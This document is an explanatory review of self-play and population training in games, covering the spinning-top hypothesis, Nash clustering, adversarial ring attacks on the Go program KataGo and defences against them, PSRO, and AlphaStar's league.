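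Elo can misrank players even when there is no cycle, as Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) point out in *On the Limitations of Elo*. Suppose A wins 55% of its games against both B and C, while B wins 99% of its games against C. If all pairs play equally often, B gets the highest rating because it wins the most games overall, even though A has a winning record against both B and C.

### The spinning top

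Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesize that games people play for skill are shaped like a spinning top, where height is the strength of a strategy and width is the amount of cycling among strategies of that strength. The shape is narrow at the bottom because losing to nearly everyone takes deliberate effort. It is wide in the middle because there are many styles of play, each good against some and bad against others. It narrows again at higher strengths because players make fewer mistakes for a particular style to exploit.

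On this account, a learner is most likely to cycle at intermediate strength. AlphaZero's search puts it above much of that range from the start, which would explain why it didn't need a population of opponents when the StarCraft program AlphaStar did. But Czarnecki and colleagues assumed the hypothesis was true when they used each program's training method to infer which part of the spinning top it had to explore, so the comparison illustrates the hypothesis but doesn't test it.

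To measure the width, they introduced Nash clustering:

1. Play all the available strategies against one another and record the payoffs in a table.
2. Find an equilibrium mix of the strategies in the table. If there are several, take the most evenly spread one.
3. Put every strategy that the mix uses into the first cluster.
4. Remove those strategies and repeat with the rest.

Suppose the table contains one strategy that beats all the others, three that beat each other in a rock-paper-scissors cycle, and one that loses to all the others. The clusters have sizes 1, 3 and 1, which makes a very small spinning top. In general, each cluster as a group does at least as well as any lower cluster, though some of its members may lose to individual strategies lower down.

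For most of their games, Czarnecki and colleagues generated 2,000 players from two standard search algorithms. They varied the players' strength by changing the search depth (up to nine moves) or the number of simulations (10, 100 or 1,000), and created 50 players at each setting with different random seeds. To fill in the weakest end of the spinning top, they made 900 of the 2,000 players try to lose. Each pair played twice, swapping who moved first. After the researchers removed players with identical results, about 1,000 typically remained.

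Eight of the tables covered small games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, and both Go and the wall-building game Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The ninth came from 900 StarCraft agents saved during AlphaStar's training. In all nine, the clusters were largest at intermediate strength. None covered chess or full-sized Go. Even on the 3×3 Go board, the strongest cluster contained more than one style of play.

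They also simulated training using these tables. A population started with the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled. Above a critical size, which varied by game, almost all populations reached the best strategy in the table. No population size prevented cycling in the disc game, while a population of one was enough in a table generated from Elo ratings.

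A population of one is plain self-play, so it cycled even in these small board games. However, the simulation was designed to always give the learner the weakest strategy that qualified. AlphaZero's search has no such bias towards small improvements.

### A condition for guaranteed improvement

The main theorem gives a condition under which training cannot cycle through strategies. If a population contains every member of some Nash cluster, any new strategy that beats every member of the population belongs to a higher cluster.

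The cluster came from an equilibrium over all the strategies remaining at that stage, so the equilibrium mix of its members does not lose on average to anything in the same cluster or a lower one. A strategy that beats every member also beats this mix, so it must come from a higher cluster. In the five-strategy example, a learner that faces only rock can move to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, and repeat this forever. Only the champion beats rock, paper and scissors, so a learner that has to beat all three must move to the champion.

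This condition is hard to meet, first because nobody knows how large the clusters are. Czarnecki and colleagues concede that there is no simple way to find the required population size without going through the entire game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly.

Beating every member of the population is also a stricter requirement than beating the population on average, which is the usual goal in training and was the requirement in the simulations above. A strategy that beats the population on average isn't guaranteed to belong to a higher cluster. In the ring from the last section, A beats B by 4, B beats C by 4 and C beats A by 1. A new strategy D that beats B by 6 but loses to A and C by 1 each would beat the three by 4/3 on average. But D would belong to a lower cluster, because it loses to the equilibrium mix of A, B and C, in which B is played only one time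 in nine.

Even when both conditions hold, they guarantee only one step. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) point out in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* that a population that covers one cluster will not necessarily cover the next. Another step is guaranteed only if the population contains another whole cluster.

### Cycles in human chess and Xiangqi

Sanjaya and colleagues looked for the spinning top in chess games between people. They sampled 120,000 Lichess games a month from 2013 to 2020, about 11.5 million in total, and added 2019 games from another server, FICS. They grouped players into rating bands, treated each band as a single strategy, and used the average result between two bands, over both colours, as the payoff. In every year, Nash clusters were largest and rings of three bands were most common at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700.

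This method has two weaknesses. Each band averages over many players, which can hide cycles between individual styles. Also, where two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with the result that Elo predicts, and Elo predictions cannot form a cycle. Most of these gaps are probably at the two ends of the rating scale, where players are scarce and where the hypothesis predicts few cycles.

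Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, in *JiangJun*. They used just over 10,000 human games from PlayOK and also found the largest clusters at middle ratings. The chess study had more than a hundred times as many games for each year, so the Xiangqi table must rely far more on filled-in gaps and small samples.

Small samples can produce rings by chance. If three players are equal and luck decides who comes out ahead in each pairing, the results form a ring one time in four. Bertrand and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping individual players separate and using only pairs who had met often. They used 4.7 million Lichess games from 2019 and 2020, in which players rated at least 2400 faced opponents rated at least 2200. When they kept only pairs with more than 80 games, the main pattern in the results was fully transitive. StarCraft II tournament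 results looked less transitive, even with a threshold of 200 games. The chess result is consistent with there being few cycles among the strongest players, but it does not test players of intermediate skill or rule out smaller cycles beneath the main pattern.

Li and colleagues also found a ring in self-play. They trained an AlphaZero-style program on Xiangqi and matched three of its checkpoints, labelled black, red and blue, at least 100 times per pair. Black beat red with probability 0.62, red beat blue with 0.54, and blue beat black with 0.63. (They name red as the winner of the last pairing, but the ring they describe requires blue.) With 100 games, the standard error is about 0.05, so red's lead over blue could be luck. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a single rating for each checkpoint. Based on the other two pairings, Elo would predict that blue beats red about 74%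 of the time, but blue won only 46%. The evidence would be weaker if the three checkpoints were picked from many because they formed a ring, rather than at random.

New attackers trained for about 150,000 steps won 25.5% of their games against the AlphaZero-style program and 8.4% against JiangJun, which trains against a mixture of its past versions. JiangJun was also the stronger player and reached an 85% win rate against the AlphaZero-style program, so the lower attacker win rate against it reflects its general strength as well as any reduction in cycling.

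### What would count against the hypothesis

Czarnecki and colleagues also define a strict version of their hypothesis, in which strategies fall into layers and every member of a higher layer beats every member of every lower one. Upsets can easily undermine this version. If a weak player beats a strong one but loses to a third player whom the strong one beats, all three must share a layer. The defeats of superhuman Go programs are upsets of this kind. Enough of these upsets would put every strategy in one layer, and the layers would no longer separate strong strategies from weak ones.

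Such upsets are compatible with Nash clusters because only whole groups have to be in order. Every payoff table can be divided into ordered clusters, so the order is not evidence for the hypothesis. Only the sizes of the clusters can test it, and they don't follow the predicted pattern in Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops between battlefields, or in Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. In both games the clusters grow towards the top, because strong play requires mixing more strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues reply that such games were invented for study, not enjoyment. That is a reasonable defence for Blotto, but full-sized poker is a popular game of skill in which strong play also requires mixing.

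A successful test is weak evidence too, because random payoff tables produce the same shape. Czarnecki and colleagues gave each strategy a skill drawn from a bell curve and set each payoff to the difference in skill plus random noise. Most strategies had middling skill, and noise easily overturned the small differences between them, so the largest clusters appeared in the middle. A spinning top in real data may therefore partly reflect how many middling players the sample contains. The StarCraft table has a similar problem, because its narrow bottom consists of early agents that all later ones had trained to beat. Its narrowness there comes from AlphaStar's training schedule and not necessarily from StarCraft.

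The samples are also tiny compared with the number of possible strategies. Tic-tac-toe alone has about 10^567 strategies that behave differently, while the sample contains 2,000 players from two families of search algorithm. A search nine moves deep covers all of tic-tac-toe but only part of Connect Four, so the top players in the Connect Four table are only the best of those sampled. The board-game tables include no neural networks with unusual blind spots.

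In the full game, cluster size would not reliably measure cycling. Every tic-tac-toe strategy that never loses belongs to the first cluster, because the most evenly spread equilibrium uses all of them. These strategies always draw against each other, though they can differ in many ways, such as how well they punish mistakes. The first cluster could therefore be very large without containing any cycle. Its size would not harm self-play, because any of these strategies is a perfect result.

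In one test, Czarnecki and colleagues considered all tic-tac-toe strategies that search to a given depth, rather than a sample, and calculated the cycle length that their identity-number construction guarantees. The guaranteed length fell rapidly with search depth, as the hypothesis predicts. But this is a lower bound, and other kinds of cycles could be longer.

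## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak attackers

KataGo, an open-source Go program created by David Wu, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. Self-play steadily improved it until it played far better than any human, yet it has lost nearly every game to an attacker that a novice can beat.

### Training an attacker against a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo and trained a second program to beat it. The attacker could not read KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position. It learned as AlphaZero does, with two changes:

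- It played against KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. Learning from KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.
- When its search reached KataGo's turn, it took the reply from KataGo's network instead of its own.

The attacker started with random weights, so Wang and colleagues first matched it with weak early checkpoints of KataGo and switched to a stronger opponent whenever the attacker's win rate passed a threshold. Once the attacker could beat the newest network, they let KataGo search more. Go programmers measure search in visits, which correspond to the simulations in AlphaZero's search.

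The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. After Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule against early passing, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

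The researchers trained another attacker against the patched program, which exploited weaknesses in KataGo's actual play. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker is a poor Go player. A co-author who is a novice beat it, and it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 games on the public server KGS. In these games its search still predicted the opponent's replies with KataGo's network, and it may have won fewer games as a result. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much.

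### The ring attack

Go players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
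2. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. The attacker fills the empty points next to the ring and captures it. If the attacker has secured enough of the rest of the board, this wins the game.

KataGo has many chances to escape, most simply by capturing the small group inside the ring. An amateur would easily do this, but KataGo plays elsewhere. For most of the game it forecasts a win with over 99% confidence, and the forecast often collapses only one move before its stones are captured.

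More search helps, but the decisive mistake comes well before the capture. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 games that KataGo lost while searching relatively little, and found that its last chance to save the game came 6.4 moves before the capture on average. In 25 losses at ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves, probably because the attacker had learned to set deeper traps. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

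People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned it from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other superhuman programs share the weakness. Without further training, the attacking program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

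Wang and colleagues call this the "cyclic attack", after the ring of stones on the board. Calling it the "ring attack" avoids confusion with strategic cycles. Their results do contain a strategic cycle, since the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker, but that cycle doesn't depend on the shape the stones form.

### Measuring a defence by the cost of an attack

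In Go, as in chess, a strong player with one weakness can get almost the same exploitability score as a hopeless player. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) also measures the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games, as a fraction of the compute used to train the defender.

Training an attacker to win half its games requires at most as much compute as training the defender, because a second copy of the defender would win half. Each successful attack sets an upper limit on the compute required, since another attack might need less. Wang and colleagues estimated that training their attacker took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later revised this to 10%.

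Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, with the following results. The attacker always had 600 visits per move, and its share of compute includes the training of any earlier attacker it started from.

| Defender | Attacker | Share of defender's compute | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attacker | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attacker | 6% | 512 | 91% |
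| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attacker | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attacker | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round defender | Fresh attacker | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round defender | Fresh attacker | 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine-round defender | Ninth-round attacker | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
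| Nine-round defender | Ninth-round attacker | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

### Training on attack positions

The KataGo project began training against the ring attack in December 2022, starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network at only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker against that network, it won 47% of games against the network at 4,096 visits.

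Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker again and beat the December 2023 network. They also found a different weakness, which they call the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones in a place where it then needs to take one back, but Go's rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. The gift attack works much less well when KataGo searches more, because the mistake shows up within a few moves.

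In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the ring attacker's from 65% to 3% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which builds larger rings. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Retraining the attacker took 293 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), or about 0.7% of the 41,511 used to train KataGo. The rest of the 9% in the table is the compute used to train the earlier attacker that this one started from.

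Pelrine copied the larger ring by hand and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next tried to anticipate new attacks by producing them during training. They started with the 2022 KataGo and the original ring attacker, and repeated two steps:

1. Train the defender until its win rate against the frozen attacker stops rising. The defender plays 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself.
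2. Freeze the defender and retrain the attacker against it.

After nine rounds of training, every attacker played every defender. If training had been cycling, old attackers would have started beating newer defenders again. With at least 16 visits per move, this did not happen. Each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier ones. The attackers also beat the defenders from earlier rounds.

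The defenders benefited from training data that still included games from every earlier round, which Tseng and colleagues say was not a deliberate choice. In effect, this was population training. The attackers trained without their old games, which dropped out of the data every round, but they still beat the old defenders. This suggests that the newer attacks exploited weaknesses that had been there all along.

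The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers in the grid did badly against their own defenders at 16 visits or more. Tseng and colleagues think these attackers got stuck during training. The ninth attacker beat all three defenders even at high search, which suggests that the defenders were not unusually robust.

The grid shows progress on both sides, but only against opponents from the same training run. To test the final defender against a new opponent, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker that had never played the first eight defenders. They started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet discovered the ring attack. The new attacker still discovered a ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's compute.

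The fresh attacker was much weaker against deeper search, winning only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. Another new attacker, which started from the finished ring attacker, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The ninth-round attacker, however, won 59% at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, so the two new attackers' results understate how vulnerable the defender was at 4,096 visits.

The defence did increase the compute needed for a successful attack. At 4,096 visits, the compute known to be enough to train an attacker that wins more than half its games rose from 2,223 GPU-days to 7,337, counting all nine rounds of attacker training. But the defence also made the defender slightly weaker at ordinary Go, and the 2022 KataGo beat it in 66% of games when both had 4,096 visits.

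Over the nine rounds, training the defenders to beat known attacks took 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers to find new ones took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Finding new attacks was therefore the bottleneck, as it could be in other schemes that rely on adversarial training, such as AI debate.

### A transformer network

KataGo and the other programs known to have the weakness use convolutional networks, though this is only probable for two closed-source programs. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, so information takes many layers to cross the board. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that the method fails on large groups.

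To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program purely through self-play. It was built on a transformer, the type of network used in language models, which can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer. The program won two of three games against professionals, and the researchers estimate that it is just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits and superhuman at 65,536.

The original ring attacker, which had never played this program before, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After retraining, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The attacker's share of compute in the table is above 100% because the transformer's training was short. The retraining alone took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer.

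As the transformer became stronger at ordinary Go, it became easier for the original attacker to beat. The same happened to a convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues trained for comparison, but at a lower strength. Transformers may therefore be slightly more robust than convolutional networks of equal strength.

### Why the weakness exists

One explanation is that self-play gives a program too narrow a range of experience. Rings of stones are rare in ordinary games, and two copies of a network that both misjudge them will not exploit the mistake in each other's play.

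The Flying Dagger, a well-known opening sequence, supports this explanation. Early versions of KataGo misplayed it until the project added positions from it to the training by hand. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer without those positions, and it lost one of its professional games largely because it misplayed the same opening. Two separate self-play runs, with different types of network, had similar gaps.

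But a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation. The nine-round defender played thousands of games against ring attackers and still lost when attackers changed details such as the size and position of the ring or the shape of the group inside it. These changes barely matter to a human, because anyone who can stop one of the attacks can almost certainly stop them all.

The transformer's defeat is evidence against the idea that convolution causes the weakness. KataGo's design also counts against the simplest version of this idea, because Wu had added components that combine information from the whole board within one layer. Architecture may still affect how severe the weakness is. Tseng and colleagues cite ResTNet, another group's hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers, which beat a convolutional network of similar size. ResTNet was more robust on a set of ring positions but still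 vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues also do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

Poor generalisation fits the evidence better. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited interview, Wu gives the example of a rule of thumb for eyes. If the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to an eye, the eye is usually false, meaning it will not protect the group. But when a group forms a ring, two eyes that look false can still make it safe. Wu thinks networks learn patterns like this from ordinary groups and wrongly apply them to rings.

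Tseng and colleagues show that the error can depend on a single stone. On an 11×11 board, they built a ring position that Black should win, but the transformer at 512 visits gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7%.

Narrow experience and poor generalisation probably combine to cause this weakness. Self-play produces few rings, so the network has to extrapolate from other groups, and each added example corrects only similar cases. All the networks that Tseng and colleagues attacked had learned by self-play, so the experiments don't show how much of the weakness comes from self-play and how much from deep learning in general. Comparing networks of the same design, some of them trained against more varied opponents, would help to separate the two.

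### Where KataGo stands

Wu says in the interview that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misevaluate, thanks to the examples added by hand. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Fights between groups can combine in too many ways for examples to cover them all, so the network will still misevaluate some unusual rings.

None of the defended programs met Tseng and colleagues' standard of "human robustness", which requires that a program not make game-losing mistakes that an ordinary skilled player would reliably avoid. The researchers suggest more efficient methods of finding attacks, training methods that use a population of opponents, and defences that keep learning during an attack.

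KataGo has since adopted transformers, in 2026. According to *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, the new networks are significantly stronger and misread fewer complicated fights. These are improvements in ordinary play, and strength in ordinary play has not protected earlier versions from ring attacks. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates do not apply directly to the current program.

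Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a public match in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, while Shin had five hours for the deciding game. The report describes that game as a contest for territory without a fierce middle-game fight, which does not sound like a ring attack.

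## Training against a population in Colonel Blotto and StarCraft II

The nine-round defence of KataGo was unintentional population training. Anyone who uses population training deliberately has to decide which players to keep and how often the learner plays against each one. One option is fictitious play, in which the learner plays against all of them equally often.

### The double oracle method

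In 2003 Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published the double oracle method, for games with too many strategies to solve directly. It solves a small part of the game and keeps enlarging that part. For a symmetric zero-sum game the steps are:

1. Fill in the payoff table for the strategies in the set so far.
2. Solve the table by finding an equilibrium mix of those strategies.
3. Search the whole game for a best response to that mix.
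4. If the best response wins nothing against the mix, stop. Otherwise add it to the set and go back to step 1.

An "oracle" is the procedure that finds a best response. The method has two because each player in a general game needs one. When the method stops, no strategy in the whole game can beat the mix, so the mix has zero exploitability.

Here is the method on rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock alone.

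| Round | Strategies in the set | Equilibrium mix | Best response | Its winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | A third each | Any | 0 |

The simple self-play loop starts the same way, but after finding scissors it trains against scissors alone and returns to rock. Double oracle still has rock and paper in its table, so it finds the uniform mix and stops.

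### Learning the best responses

Nobody can list all the strategies in a video game or compute an exact best response. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduced a learned version called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO ("policy" is the field's word for a trained strategy). Each strategy in the set is a frozen neural network, and simulated matches fill in the table. To approximate a best response, a new network trains by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn at random from the mix, then joins the set.

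The rule for choosing the mix can vary. Equal weight on all past players gives fictitious play, and weights from an equilibrium of the table give double oracle with learned responses. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a network trained only against an equilibrium mix may play badly in situations the mix never reaches, so they give every stored player a minimum chance of being the opponent.

### Measuring a population

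The output of PSRO is a set of players, so it needs a measure for sets. Balduzzi and colleagues define the performance of population P against population Q as the average payoff when each side plays its best mix of its own members:

```
performance(P, Q) = max over mixes p of P, min over mixes q of Q, of u(p, q)
```

Let Q contain rock, paper and scissors. If P contains only rock, its performance is −1. With rock and paper, P does best by playing paper two thirds of the time, which limits its average loss to 1/3. With all three strategies its performance is 0.

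Adding a player to P can never lower this number, whatever Q contains, because every old mix is still available with the new player's probability set to zero. A single network has no such guarantee, since training overwrites its old strategy. But adding a player doesn't always improve the population's performance. A second copy of rock, for example, leaves it unchanged because it adds no new mixes.

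Population performance also misses some differences between populations. Suppose one population in the disc game has three evenly spaced players near the centre, and another has three near the rim. Each trio can reproduce the equilibrium strategy at the centre by mixing its players, so the two trios tie, but the outer trio wins far more from an opponent who always plays one strategy. Balduzzi and colleagues capture this difference with a second measure, effective diversity. It is the average winnings of one player against another when both are drawn independently from the population's equilibrium mix, with losses counted as zero. Rock-paper-scissors scores 1/3, because three of the nine possible pairings are wins worth 1. At a tenth of the stakes it scores 1/30. A population with one champion that beats everyone else scores zero, because the equilibrium mix contains only the champion.

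### The Blotto and Lotto experiments

Balduzzi and colleagues compared four training methods on two games full of cycles. In their version of Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide 10 coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and the player with more areas wins the game. Every fixed division loses to some other division. For example, 5–5–0 beats 4–3–3, which beats 6–2–2, which beats 5–5–0.

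The second game, differentiable Lotto, places nine customers at random points in a square. Each player spreads a fixed amount of capacity over several servers, and customers mostly go to the nearest ones. The payoff changes smoothly as the servers move, so the researchers could find better responses with gradient steps, whereas in Blotto they used reinforcement learning.

The methods differed in whom a new player trained against:

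- **Self-play:** the newest player only.
- **Uniform response:** all past players equally.
- **Nash response:** an equilibrium mix of past players.
- **Rectified Nash response:** each member of the equilibrium mix trains only against the members that it beats or ties with.

Training each player only against opponents it already beats builds on its strengths and pushes the players outwards, which raises effective diversity. Training rock against paper would make it more like scissors, and if all three players repaired their weaknesses in this way, they would drift towards the centre and lose their variety. Training on strengths can go wrong when every player has an exploit that works against only one opponent, because the population then fills up with narrow specialists.

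Each method got the same number of calls to the best-response procedure. The rectified method had the best population performance in both games, the Nash and uniform methods were about equal, and self-play came last. However, self-play outputs only its final player, and any single fixed division in Blotto loses to some other division, so a population that could mix its members had a large advantage from the start.

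Balduzzi and colleagues therefore ran the comparison again, keeping every player that self-play had produced. In Lotto, self-play still came last, but by a smaller margin. In Blotto, it slightly outperformed both the Nash and the uniform methods, so most of its deficit there had come from discarding old players, not from training against the wrong ones. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors learner that cycles from rock to paper to scissors has produced every strategy it needs after three steps.

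### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Each player controls one of three races, which have different units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the game. The program first imitated 971,000 recorded human games, which placed it above 84% of human players. It then trained by reinforcement learning in a league of twelve learners, four per race, which regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league. After 44 days the league held almost 900 players.

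The learners had three roles:

- **Main agents** (three) were the players that DeepMind wanted to end up with. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat.
- **Main exploiters** (three) looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. When one beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and reset the learner to the network that imitated humans.
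- **League exploiters** (six) trained against all past players, looking for strategies that nobody in the league could handle. After saving a copy, each had a 25% chance of a reset.

An exploiter only has to find a weakness that the main agents then have to repair. It does not have to play well overall, and the ring attacker in Go did not.

When a learner meets past players equally often, it wastes most of its games on opponents that it already beats. AlphaStar's main agents instead met past players in proportion to how hard they were to beat. If w_B is the learner's win rate against player B, then

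```
P(opponent is B) = (1 − w_B)^p / (sum of (1 − w_C)^p over all candidates C)
```

where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. With three candidates and p = 2, the formula gives:

| Learner's win rate against the opponent | Share of games if all are equal | Share of games if prioritised |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 33% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 33% | 92% |

Prioritising opponents matters most when exploits are rare. A learner that maximises its average result over 900 opponents can ignore the one that always beats it. Prioritised selection keeps matching the learner with that opponent until the learner can handle it.

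The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's European server. Inside the league, recent main agents consistently beat older ones, and the equilibrium mix of all saved players put most of its weight on recent ones. The main agents also improved against 17 strategies that were not used in the league's training. These results fit steady progress better than cycling.

The league still contained many cycles. Vinyals and colleagues counted groups of three players in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first, each at least 70% of the time. They found about 3,000,000 such cycles with at least one exploiter and about 200 with main agents only. Part of this difference arises because nine of the twelve learners were exploiters, so far more of the possible trios include one.

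### Rating and forgetting

Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments, with one race on one map, to find out which parts of the league mattered. In the first set, they varied the opponents in a league that had only main agents. They measured each player's Elo rating against a fixed set of test opponents and its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Worst win rate against past versions |
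|---|---|---|
| Past versions, equally often | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half prioritised past | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced players rated almost as high as those trained with the mixture, but on average some older version beat them in more than half of their games. The mixture removed this weakness without lowering the rating. Training only against past versions also prevented forgetting, but it produced much weaker players for the same amount of training.

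Adding exploiters raised the rating further, from 1,540 with main agents alone to 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with league exploiters as well. With the same additions, the population performance of the whole league, expressed as an expected win rate, rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. Some of the rating gain may reflect the choice of test opponents. These included 20 league exploiters from the full run, which agents that had trained against exploiters were better prepared to face.

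*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives each exploiter a goal and reports that these exploiters find weaknesses much better than AlphaStar's did.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, which plays the five-against-five video game Dota 2, trained with a much simpler population that had no exploiters. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it against its latest version in 80% of games and against older versions in the other 20%. The chance of choosing each older version depended on an estimate of how much the learner could still gain from playing it. The researchers also randomised the characters and equipment in each game, which gave the program more varied experience than its opponents alone would have.

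In April 2019, after ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0 in a version of the game limited to 17 of its 117 characters. OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days to look for weaknesses. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that its opponents abandoned. Of the 3,193 teams that played, 29 beat it, winning 42 games between them, so at least one team won more than once.

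Defeating human champions at a complex game with hidden information therefore doesn't require a full league. But the public test was a weaker search for exploits than the attack that beat KataGo, because each team played only a few games and no program trained against a frozen copy. It is also unclear from one successful long run how much the 20% of games against older versions contributed.

### Comparing ways to choose opponents

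Smaller experiments can change how opponents are chosen and keep the rest the same. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, used ten-round matches of rock-paper-scissors in which players could see the last three rounds. The researchers trained one player with each method of choosing opponents, then played 100 checkpoints from each run against each other.

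Training against the latest version produced clear cycling. Training against the more recent half of past versions produced a player that beat those versions but lost to slightly older ones. When training used the full history of versions as opponents, each checkpoint beat most of its predecessors. PSRO with an equilibrium mix also improved overall, but checkpoints after the 37th lost to those from the 20th to the 26th.

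When Hernandez and colleagues compared whole populations instead, they found almost no difference between the methods, and plain self-play did slightly better than full history and PSRO. As in Blotto, self-play had quickly cycled through rock, paper and scissors, and mixes of those can reproduce almost any strategy in the game. Training against old opponents therefore seems to matter most when only the final checkpoint will be used.

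A wind farm experiment by Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, reported in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), at first seems to contradict this. They trained a controller for two simulated turbines against an adversary that falsified its sensor readings. In one scheme, each new controller trained against only the newest adversary; in another, it trained against all earlier adversaries equally; in a third, the two sides learned at the same time. They then tested the best controller from each scheme against the strongest adversaries from all of them. The controller trained against only the newest adversary did best by far, producing about 8% more power in its worst case than turbines without coordinated steering, while other controllers lost 32% and 39%.

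That scheme also produced the most forgetting. Some of its controllers lost the ability to cope with accurate sensors or ordinary noise, and later ones had to relearn it. Quick and colleagues chose each scheme's best controller after training, which favours a scheme whose results vary widely, and they tested on only five wind conditions. The result is stronger evidence for saving and testing every checkpoint than for the claim that training against the newest opponent is enough.

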